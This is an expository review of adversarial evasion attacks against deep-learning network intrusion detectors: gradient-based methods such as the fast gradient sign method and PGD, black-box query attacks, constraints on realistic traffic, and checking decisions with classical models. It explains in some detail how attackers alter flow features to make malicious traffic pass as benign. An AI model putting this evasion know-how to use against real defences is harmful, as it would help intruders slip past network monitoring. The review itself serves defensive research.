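# Adversarial robustness of deep-learning network intrusion detectors, and checking their decisions with a classical model

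## Intrusion detectors, evasion and the measures used to test them

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it classifies traffic as malicious. It only needs to see the traffic, so one installation can cover many devices, whereas a host-based detector runs on the machine it protects. Older detectors look for signatures, which are patterns that experts recorded from earlier intrusions. Signatures rarely cause false alarms, but they miss new intrusions, and someone has to keep the list current. Anomaly detectors instead flag departures from a description of normal behaviour, so they catch some new intrusions but raise more false alarms. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attribute the move to machine learning largely to the work of keeping signatures current.

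Much recent research uses deep neural networks to classify network traffic as malicious or benign. A small, deliberate change to the input can make such a network label malicious traffic as benign. One proposed remedy is to check the neural network's decisions with a second, simpler model. Judging that remedy requires some knowledge of what input a detector receives and how researchers measure its performance.

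### From packets to an alert

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that gives its source, destination and protocol. Most of the detectors discussed here classify flows rather than individual packets. Software creates a flow by summarising the packets of one connection as a row of numbers. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, which documents a widely used data set, the Institute's tool CICFlowMeter labels the direction of a connection's first packet "forward" and the direction of replies "backward". TCP connections have a formal start and finish, so a TCP flow normally ends when one side closes the connection. UDP has no formal finish, so the tool ends a UDP flow after a timeout. The user sets that timeout (the Institute's example is 600 seconds), so the same packets can produce different flows under different settings.

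CICFlowMeter computes more than 80 features for each flow, including its duration, the number of packets in each direction, the largest, smallest and average packet sizes, the time between packets, the bytes per second and the time the connection was idle. None of them records the packets' contents. Network equipment can also export flow records, and *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines an internet standard for exchanging them.

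The row still needs preparation, because a byte count may run into the millions while a count of header flags stays near zero. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, who tested three detectors on traffic from smart-home devices, used the common recipe:

x_norm = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the feature's average over the training data and σ its standard deviation. If training flows last 10 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a 50-second flow enters the model as 2. Researchers often state the size of an attacker's change in these rescaled units, so a change of 0.1 would mean two seconds in this example. Raj and colleagues describe a change of 0.01 as 1% of the feature's range, but under their formula it is a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is always less than 1% of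 the range and often much less.

The model then turns the row into a score. Ennaji and colleagues describe a neural network as a function from n input numbers to m outputs, one per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the model predicts the class with the largest number. With only two classes, the detector can use just the score s for "malicious" and raise an alert if s ≥ τ. The operator chooses the threshold τ. Lowering it catches more malicious flows but also produces more false alarms.

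Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on flows whose true class is known. The Institute knew the classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because it had staged the intrusions itself. It labelled each flow by matching addresses, ports and protocol against the attack schedule.

### The models

A deep model is a neural network with several layers. The simplest kind, the feed-forward network, passes the row of features through its layers in order. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. A convolutional network slides small filters across neighbouring values, which suits traffic arranged as an array or a time series. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps; the usual example is the long short-term memory network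 (LSTM). An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic, so a large reconstruction error marks a flow as unusual. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) describes the use of all four on network data.

Published labels for these models can be misleading. The "CNN" of Raj and colleagues is actually a feed-forward network of six fully connected layers with 256 units each. Their LSTM receives all 30 features of a flow as a single time step, so it has no sequence to process.

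The classical models are machine-learning classifiers that are not neural networks, and five of them recur in work on checking a deep model:

- A decision tree sorts a flow through a chain of threshold tests on single features (does it last longer than three seconds?) until it arrives at a class.
- A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random resample of the data with random subsets of features on offer at each split, and takes a majority vote.
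- Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- A support vector machine places a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as it can.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training flows and gives a new flow the commonest class among the most similar ones.

Ennaji and colleagues rate classical models as easier to interpret but weak against complex intrusions, and credit deep models with learning useful features by themselves. That advantage is hard to find on ready-made flow features. On unaltered traffic, the random forest of Raj and colleagues reached 99.98% accuracy and their LSTM 99.36%. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2025) describes an older comparison in which a decision tree outperformed a neural network, a support vector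 machine and nearest neighbours, catching 95% of malicious inputs at a 1% false positive rate. These classifiers were considerably less accurate on kinds of intrusion absent from the training data. So a classical checker need not be a poor detector, at least while nobody is trying to fool it.

### Two senses of "attack", and what the attacker knows

In network security, "attack" means malicious activity such as a password-guessing campaign or a flood of requests, while in machine learning it means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. Ibitoye and colleagues distinguish the two and point out that many network defences contain no learned model, so the second kind of attack cannot target them. The first kind can be called malicious traffic, which leaves "attack" for the second. A single flow can involve both, as when someone floods a server and also shapes the flood so that the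 detector scores it as benign. The data sets use "attack" in the first sense throughout.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on models by when they happen. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training, while in evasion the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some measure of distance, but the model classifies it differently. Tests cap the distance with a perturbation budget, written ε, and usually compute the change from the model's own loss. With images, "close" can mean that a person sees no difference. People don't look at network flows that way, so it matters instead whether the altered traffic still does its harm.

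The difficulty of evasion depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real intruders know this much, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the responses to its queries. On a network, even these responses may be limited. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attacker whose only feedback is whether an acknowledgement arrives. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these extremes, and might include the architecture but not the parameters. Grey-box studies often assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses, which is reasonable for research detectors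 built on a public tool like CICFlowMeter.

An attacker who cannot compute an adversarial change against the target model can compute it against another model, the surrogate, and try the result on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. Raj and colleagues tested their random forest this way, with adversarial examples computed against their neural network. They call the setting grey-box in one place and black-box in another, an example of how loosely the field uses these labels.

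The levels of attacker knowledge are even less exact for a defence made of two models, since an attacker may know everything about the deep model and nothing about the one that checks it. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box attacks in which the attacker's knowledge of the defence is stated explicitly. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and targets all of it. They also warn that defences in this field have a history of looking sound against weak attackers and then failing against stronger ones.

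### Keeping score

Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 flows, of which 500 are malicious.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign flows | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

Accuracy is the share of all flows classified correctly, here (450 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 97.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never raised an alert would score 95% on the same flows. Recall, which some papers call the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of malicious flows that trigger an alert, here 450 / 500 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that trigger an alert, here 190 / 9,500 = 2%. An operator's staff have to deal with these false alerts, and Saini and colleagues list alert fatigue and loss of trust among the consequences of a rising rate.

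Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%, and gives the detector that never raises an alert only 50%. Precision, the share of alerts that are justified, is 450 / 640, about 70%. Raj and colleagues define accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall), but no false positive rate. They also sort flows into twelve classes, so a port scan labelled as a vulnerability scan counts as an error, though a detector in service would raise an alert either way.

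All these figures are computed at a single threshold τ. Lowering τ raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under the curve of one plotted against the other. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose, so two detectors with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

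Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim, which for a detector usually means being classed as benign. If an attacker alters the 450 malicious flows that a detector caught and 360 of them now pass, the attack success rate is 360 / 450 = 80%. A researcher who started from all 500 malicious flows, including the 50 that the detector had already missed, could report 410 / 500 = 82% for the same attack. Recall falls from 90% to 18%. Accuracy over the whole test set falls only from 97.6% (the clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs) to 94%, because the benign flows are unchanged and make up most of the set. A paper that reports only accuracy under attack can therefore make a detector that now misses most malicious flows look only slightly worse.

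### The data sets

Hardly any published tests ran on a live network. Most use one of a handful of public data sets, whose labels and realism have drawn criticism.

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a data set from 1999, without its many redundant records. Its makers at the University of New Brunswick (UNB) concede that it may not represent real networks perfectly.
- CIC-IDS2017 holds five days of traffic from July 2017, with simulated everyday behaviour of 25 users and staged intrusions from the second day on, as the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* sets out.
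- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is the Institute's larger follow-up, in which 50 attacking machines ran seven intrusion scenarios against an organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers.
- UNSW-NB15 mixes real normal activity with synthetic malicious traffic of nine types, in 2,540,044 records with 49 features, by the count of its publisher UNSW, the University of New South Wales.
- NF-UQ-NIDS merges UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two data sets from internet-connected devices into one common flow format. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* gives 11,994,893 flows for its first version and 75,987,976 for its second.
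- ACI-IoT-2023, from the US Army Cyber Institute, records wired and wireless traffic in an emulated home network of physical devices, as Nack, McKenzie and Bastian (2024), in *ACI-IoT-2023*, describe it.

The mix of traffic varies widely between data sets, and even between versions of the same one. Benign flows make up 77% of the first version of NF-UQ-NIDS and 33% of the second. Raj and colleagues count 27% in ACI-IoT-2023, so a detector that raised an alert on every flow there would be right 73% of the time. These differences alone mean that accuracy figures from different data sets are not comparable. A result on NF-UQ-NIDS also does not independently confirm one on UNSW-NB15, because NF-UQ-NIDS includes the UNSW-NB15 traffic.

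### Secondary verification

In secondary verification, a separate classical model checks or replaces the deep model's decision, in the hope that a change computed to fool the deep model will not also fool the classical one. This can help only to the extent that the two models err on different inputs. Ennaji and colleagues state the same condition for combinations of models in general.

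## Why small changes to the input mislead a deep detector

The reason a deep model makes mistakes partly determines whether a second model would repeat them. One line of algebra can show how small input changes mislead a deep model, but researchers still disagree about why deep models are so sensitive to them. Most of that debate concerns images rather than network traffic.

### The gradient with respect to the input

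During training, backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient, and each training step moves the parameters a short way against it to lower the loss. With the parameters fixed, backpropagation can also compute how much the loss would change if each feature of the flow changed slightly. An attacker can then move the features in the direction that raises the loss.

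Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original row of features, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that row, and "sign" reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1. Every feature moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a malicious flow, a higher loss means a lower "malicious" score. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change of at most ε per feature would raise it more.

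Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so a network's confidence doesn't reliably show when it has been misled.

### Forty small changes

A toy detector shows why the formula is effective. It multiplies each of 40 rescaled features by a weight, adds the results and raises an alert if the total is above zero. Half of the weights are +0.5 and half are −0.5. One malicious flow has a total of +1.5, so it triggers an alert.

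An attacker could lower each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raise each feature that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the total by only 0.05, but the 40 changes together reduce it by 2.0. The total drops from 1.5 to −0.5 and the alert disappears. The logistic function converts these totals into probabilities, giving 82% malicious before the change and 38% after it. In general, changing each feature by ε in this way reduces the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features.

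The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If each feature moved by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel and the total would typically shift by about 0.3. Fewer than one in a million such random changes would suppress the alert. A detector can therefore withstand ordinary measurement noise and still fail against a change chosen to mislead it. The chosen change here moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation, so no single feature looks odd, though a real connection might not be able to produce the whole altered row.

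For a weighted sum like this one, the one-step formula gives the worst possible change exactly. A deep network's gradient varies from point to point, so a single step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) summarises the main later methods that correct for this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the budget. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that moves an input across the model's decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small change that alters the model's decision. Other methods estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, so an attacker does not strictly need access to the model's internals.

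### Demonstrations on traffic detectors

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked Kitsune, a lightweight detector built from autoencoders, in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*. They reported that changing an average of 1.38 input features was enough to fool it.

The tests changed few features, but by large amounts. Kitsune rescales each feature so that normal values lie between 0 and 1, and in the main comparison the largest shift averaged about 4.5. Clements and colleagues present these tests as hiding malicious traffic, but they describe the starting points as 1,000 benign inputs. If that description is right, the tests produced false alarms. Changing the detector's decision in the opposite direction was harder. The same method had to change 8.74 features on average, and the one-step formula succeeded only 4% of the time. The researchers altered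 the rows of features directly, not the traffic.

White-box attacks succeeded more often against a more conventional detector. In *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization*, AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) trained a network with three hidden layers on 28 features from UNSW-NB15. Under three of their four attacks, 99.9% or more of the malicious flows passed as benign. Under the fourth, which altered one feature at a time, 64.4% did. These rates include flows that the detector would have missed without an attack, when it missed 18.4% of malicious flows.

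The Edinburgh study *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, first published in 2020) gave the attacker much less knowledge and control. Its three deep detectors each reached 98.7% accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The simulated attacker saw only whether a flow passed, and could change only 22 of the 65 features, mostly time-based ones, by at most 20% each. Five black-box methods still disguised up to 35.7% of 50,000 malicious flows, and each method's average across the three detectors was between 17% and 31%. The number of queries per success ranged from about 360 to about 95,000, depending on the method, and 95,000 would be hard to hide on a real network.

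Success varied widely with the type of intrusion. Two kinds of flooding almost never evaded detection, while more than half of the infiltration flows did. Zhang and colleagues found that the easiest flows to disguise were those their detectors already recognised poorly, and attributed this to vague decision boundaries. Part of the pattern may come from how successes were counted, if they included flows that the detectors already missed.

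### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has asked which deep detectors are most fragile. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained five networks, with one to five hidden layers, on 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and applied the one-step formula at increasing budgets. All five caught at least 99.9% of malicious flows when nobody altered them. Recall for the shallowest and the deepest then diverged:

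| ε | One hidden layer | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.06 | 99.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.08 | 93.3% | 24.6% |
| 0.10 | 70.0% | 0% |

At the largest perturbation budget, the deepest detector missed every malicious flow and still scored 80% accuracy, because most of the test traffic was benign. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, since the two deepest networks also contain a much wider layer than the others. The network with four hidden layers was even slightly more robust than the one with three.

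*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a later and much larger experiment by the same researchers, compared about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the same data set. It used 12 to 123 input features and three gradient attacks. Attack success rose with depth under all three attacks. It also rose with the number of features, except that models with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than models with 30. The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation, a function that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Attacks on this design succeeded less than 30% of the time even at ε = 0.5, a very large limit on the size of the input changes.

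Some of that resistance may be illusory. elShehaby and Matrawy credit ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. Where ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so the attack cannot use it to find a direction. But masking the gradient does not necessarily make a network harder to fool. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) notes that other researchers had already used approximate gradients to break the leading defences based on masking. The finding about depth is more reliable, since it held for every activation function in the experiment.

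The broadest recent comparison, by Alatawi, tests eight attacks against fifteen detectors on NF-UQ-NIDS, using adversarial examples computed on a surrogate network. Without defences, the average attack success rate was 41%. Detectors that read bytes instead of flow features have been tested less. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that four traffic models, at least three of them transformers (the architecture behind current language models), lost more performance when important bytes were altered than when random bytes were. That test measured sensitivity and did not search for the most damaging change.

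### Why networks are this sensitive

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research. Three explanations have received the most attention, and each leads to a different expectation for network traffic.

**Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so over short distances a network behaves much like the toy detector. The more inputs it has, the more small changes add up. Two results support this account. A formula derived from it produces inputs that mislead networks, and a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits.

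Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights. By this estimate, a small colour image with 3,072 values is about 9 times as exposed as a flow with 40 features, rather than the 77 times expected if the effect grew in proportion to the number of inputs. In their experiments, this dependence survived training but faded under strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's sensitivity low.

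Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score grows with the number of features, just as the change to it does. If the toy detector has 80 features, the attacker can move the total by 4 instead of 2, but the flow's own total will typically have doubled too. When they enlarged images of digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change needed to make a linear classifier fail was about as visible as before. That is compatible with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result if the classifier was well regularised. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection. It found that networks are less linear along the line that the one-step formula follows than in random directions.

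Evidence from network traffic only partly supports the idea that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. Attack success rates do rise between 30 features and 123. elShehaby and Matrawy's comparison with 784-pixel digit images also fits. At ε = 0.1, a digit classifier with one hidden layer fell from 88% accuracy to 35%, while a traffic detector of the same depth kept 70% recall. But their digit networks performed poorly even before the attack, and 0.1 of a pixel's scale is not equivalent to 0.1 of a standard deviation. The collapse of the five-layer traffic detector is harder to explain, because it too had few inputs and the vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive hardly depends on architecture.

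A second explanation is that the data contains features that predict the class but are easily disrupted. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input x, and writes the class y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely on features that are useful but not robust.

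The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

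If fragile features belong to the data, they are a serious problem for secondary verification, because two models trained on the same traffic may both learn them, and a change aimed at one will then mislead the other. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. They concede that adversarial examples may have other causes too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. A second model is much more likely to catch attacks that exploit those. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile patterns are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

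For network traffic, the support is indirect. In the 2026 experiment, the top 12 features accounted for about 95% of total importance, yet detectors using 30 or more features classified clean traffic better, so the weaker features do carry some signal. Attacks also succeeded more often as more of these features were added. But the importance score rates each feature separately on unaltered data, so it cannot show which features stay useful under attack, and elShehaby and Matrawy did not repeat the relabelling experiment. The definition of a robust feature also changes for traffic, because it depends on which changes are allowed, and here those are the changes an intruder can actually make.

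*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a newer explanation, based on how networks store features. It builds on evidence that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features therefore overlap, and small changes to several irrelevant ones can disturb the one that matters. The paper's direct causal tests use toy models. A detector with 30 inputs and 64 first-layer neurons seems to have less need to overlap features, though this is a guess.

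An altered flow is an adversarial example only if the detector's classification changes while the correct one stays the same. Slowing a flood to a trickle might change the classification, but it would also end the attack. Adversarial examples therefore exist only where the learned boundary differs from the true one, and Tanay and Griffin explain how the two can differ greatly without any loss of accuracy. Real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Training fixes the boundary where it cuts through the data but barely constrains it elsewhere, so the boundary can tilt until it runs close alongside the data.

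A small change to one of two nearly identical features can mislead a detector. Suppose their difference d stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in the training flows, and a third feature, z, is +1 for malicious flows and −1 for benign ones. The correct rule is to raise an alert when z is above zero. A model that learns to raise one when z + 20d is above zero makes no mistakes on the training data, since 20d never exceeds 0.2 in size. But shifting d to −0.06 gives a malicious flow a score of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model raises no alert even though z is unchanged.

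This account fits network traffic well because CICFlowMeter computes its 80-odd features from the same few packets, so many features are correlated and the data barely vary in some directions. Zhang and colleagues' vague boundaries are a related observation. The account is incomplete, at least for images, because *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work that found adversarial examples inside the region that real data occupy. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) adds that, on an artificial high-dimensional data set, any model with even a small error rate must make a mistake close to a typical input. That argument should weaken as the number of input features shrinks.

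The boundary account also implies that some attacks that fool a traffic detector may be impossible to carry out. Two features may almost always agree because they measure nearly the same thing. The detector fails on a row in which they disagree, but there may be no sequence of packets that produces such a row.

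## Which changes an attacker can make to real traffic

An intruder can change a detector's input features only through the packets they send, because flow software computes the features from those packets. Most of the tests described so far instead edited the features directly.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an attacker on a real network could edit feature rows only by controlling the software that extracts the features. An intruder with that much access could simply disable the detector.

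### From packets to rows, and not back

The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from research on malicious software. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of rows the feature space. A function φ turns an object z, here some traffic, into its row x = φ(z). An attacker applies a transformation T to the traffic itself, and the detector receives

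φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here δ is the change the attacker wanted to make to the row, and η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the altered object has to remain valid. For example, lengthening a single packet also changes the flow's total bytes, average packet size and bytes per second. The attacker doesn't choose these extra changes to mislead the model, so they may help or hinder the attack.

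An attacker generally cannot compute a misleading row and then work backwards through φ to the packets, because many different packet sequences produce the same row and some rows correspond to no packets at all. There is also usually no gradient to follow from the row back to the packets, since the software counts whole packets and discards most of their detail. Attacks on rows often rely on the assumption that matching traffic exists, and *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cautions that this may not hold in practice.

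### A flow that cannot exist

Suppose a client sends 10 packets containing 6,000 bytes over two seconds. An attack on the row of features that describes this traffic changes each feature slightly, in whichever direction lowers the "malicious" score.

| Feature | Original flow | Row after the attack | Row after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Bytes sent | 6,000 | 5,700 | 5,700 |
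| Duration (seconds) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 600 | 640 | 570 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 3,300 | 2,591 |

The attacked row is impossible, even though no change exceeds 10%. It lists 10.4 packets, but a packet count must be a whole number. Rounding to 10 doesn't help, because ten packets averaging 640 bytes contain 6,400 bytes and the row lists 5,700. Sending 5,700 bytes in 2.2 seconds also gives a rate of 2,591 bytes per second, not the 3,300 listed.

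The last column keeps the packet count, the total and the duration, and recomputes the mean size and the rate from them. The attack had raised both, but the recomputed values are lower than they were before the attack. If those increases lowered the score, the repair may bring the alert back. The attacker also had fewer choices than appear in the table, since three of the numbers determine the other two. The earlier calculation, in which 40 small changes added up to suppress an alert, assumed that the attacker could set all 40 features independently.

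An attacker might not be able to produce traffic that matches even the repaired row. The missing 300 bytes may have been part of what made the traffic harmful, and the server might answer a shorter request differently, which would change the features that describe its replies.

### Kinds of constraint

Some constraints apply to one feature at a time. A packet count must be a whole number. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow collectors cap a flow's duration. Other constraints link features, either by arithmetic, as in the table, or through protocol rules. For example, a UDP flow cannot have TCP flags.

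Other studies classify features by who controls them. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) distinguishes features that the attacker sets directly, those the attacker can influence only by repeating behaviour across flows, and those the remote host or the network determines. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied a similar rule to CIC-IDS2017, assuming that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. Under this rule, attackers could change 42 of the 82 features.

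The altered traffic must also still work as an attack, which is much harder to check. The surest way is to replay the traffic and see what it does, but data sets don't always include the original packets. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) instead required each feature to stay within the range already seen for that type of intrusion. This is a weak guarantee, since traffic can do no harm even when every feature is within its usual range.

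Pierazzi and colleagues add two requirements that cannot be expressed in a row of feature values. The altered object should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes should survive any processing before the object reaches the model. For example, a firewall that reassembles packets could undo a change to how the data was split.

Many studies enforce only some of these constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on models that use tabular data, concludes that leaving out such constraints often produces unrealistic examples. Enforcing a few of them doesn't guarantee realistic examples either, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) acknowledges about its own constrained attack.

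### What enforcing the constraints does to attacks

Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) learned their constraints from data. They listed every candidate rule of a certain form, such as "this service runs only over TCP", and deleted every rule that at least one genuine record broke. This left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD, which they had cut from 41 features to 11. They chose the most permissive form of rule to give the attacker the most freedom.

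They then ran projected gradient descent, which changes all the features a little at each step. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the adversarial examples broke a rule. A solver tried to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features, and any it could not repair counted as failed attacks. Enforcing the rules this way restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, but that figure comes from a data set of phishing websites. Accuracy also rose on NSL-KDD once long attack runs began to produce examples that the solver could not repair.

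The researchers also tested their own method, which alters one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the solver could repair almost all of those. With projected gradient descent, nearly 60% broke a rule.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the resulting examples were invalid. Discarding these reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. But the filter only discards invalid examples and doesn't search for nearby valid ones that would also fool the model. The result is therefore better evidence that standard attacks often make invalid changes than that a detector would withstand a careful attacker. The published filter checks protocols, services and flags, but not whether sizes and counts are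 arithmetically consistent, so some of the examples it keeps may also be impossible.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same Pennsylvania State University group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its attack built the constraints into the search instead of applying them afterwards. Whenever the attack changed a feature, it also adjusted the protocol and everything that depended on it. More than 95% of attempts still succeeded on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Against one of the NSL-KDD models, the attack changed about four of 123 inputs on average.

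They also restricted the attacker to randomly chosen features, testing 55,723 combinations. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 features. With five it was still just under 50%, even though the model had recognised the starting examples with particular confidence. Random selection is a poor model of an intruder, though, since the five features might include some that only the victim's server determines. The detectors were also weak before any attack, with 77% accuracy on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15, and the constraints covered protocol rules but not arithmetic.

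The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, methods that change every feature at once mostly violate the constraints, while methods that change a few well-chosen features satisfy them easily, so constraints of this kind do much less to stop careful attacks.

Zaro's experiment tested attacks on two neural networks and two tree-based models. After each attack, it rounded whole-number features, kept values within the range of the training data and put each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Even so, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke an arithmetic identity that every unaltered flow satisfied. Enforcing the identities barely changed how many flows the detectors caught.

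That may be because the attacks already rarely succeeded. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of malicious flows under the strongest attack with a budget of up to 0.2, which is enough to nearly double a typical feature. Restricting the attacker to 42 features may have mattered more than the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes to 22 of 65 features and also saw far lower success than in less restricted tests, where evasion was nearly total.

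### Altering the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their theory on Android apps, not network traffic. From a collection of about 170,000 apps, they took malicious ones that a classifier had detected and added working code from benign apps to make the classifier accept them. Excluding apps on which their software tools crashed, this succeeded every time and usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

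They repeated this against a version of the classifier designed to make attackers change more features. The attack had to change more features but still succeeded every time, because nothing about a real app limits an attacker to small changes. A test with a small perturbation budget had therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. The same could happen with traffic, since an intruder needs the altered flow to work but doesn't need it to resemble the original.

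Getting the knowledge needed to evade an intrusion detector can be harder for an attacker than altering packets. Apruzzese and colleagues rate attacks on five criteria: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and whether the attacker alters traffic or rows of feature data. In the most realistic case, the attacker has a foothold on some machine in the network, alters real traffic, can guess some of the features and gets no feedback. Alerts go to the security staff, so an intruder usually cannot tell whether a flow raised one. Repeated attempts also risk setting off other defences.

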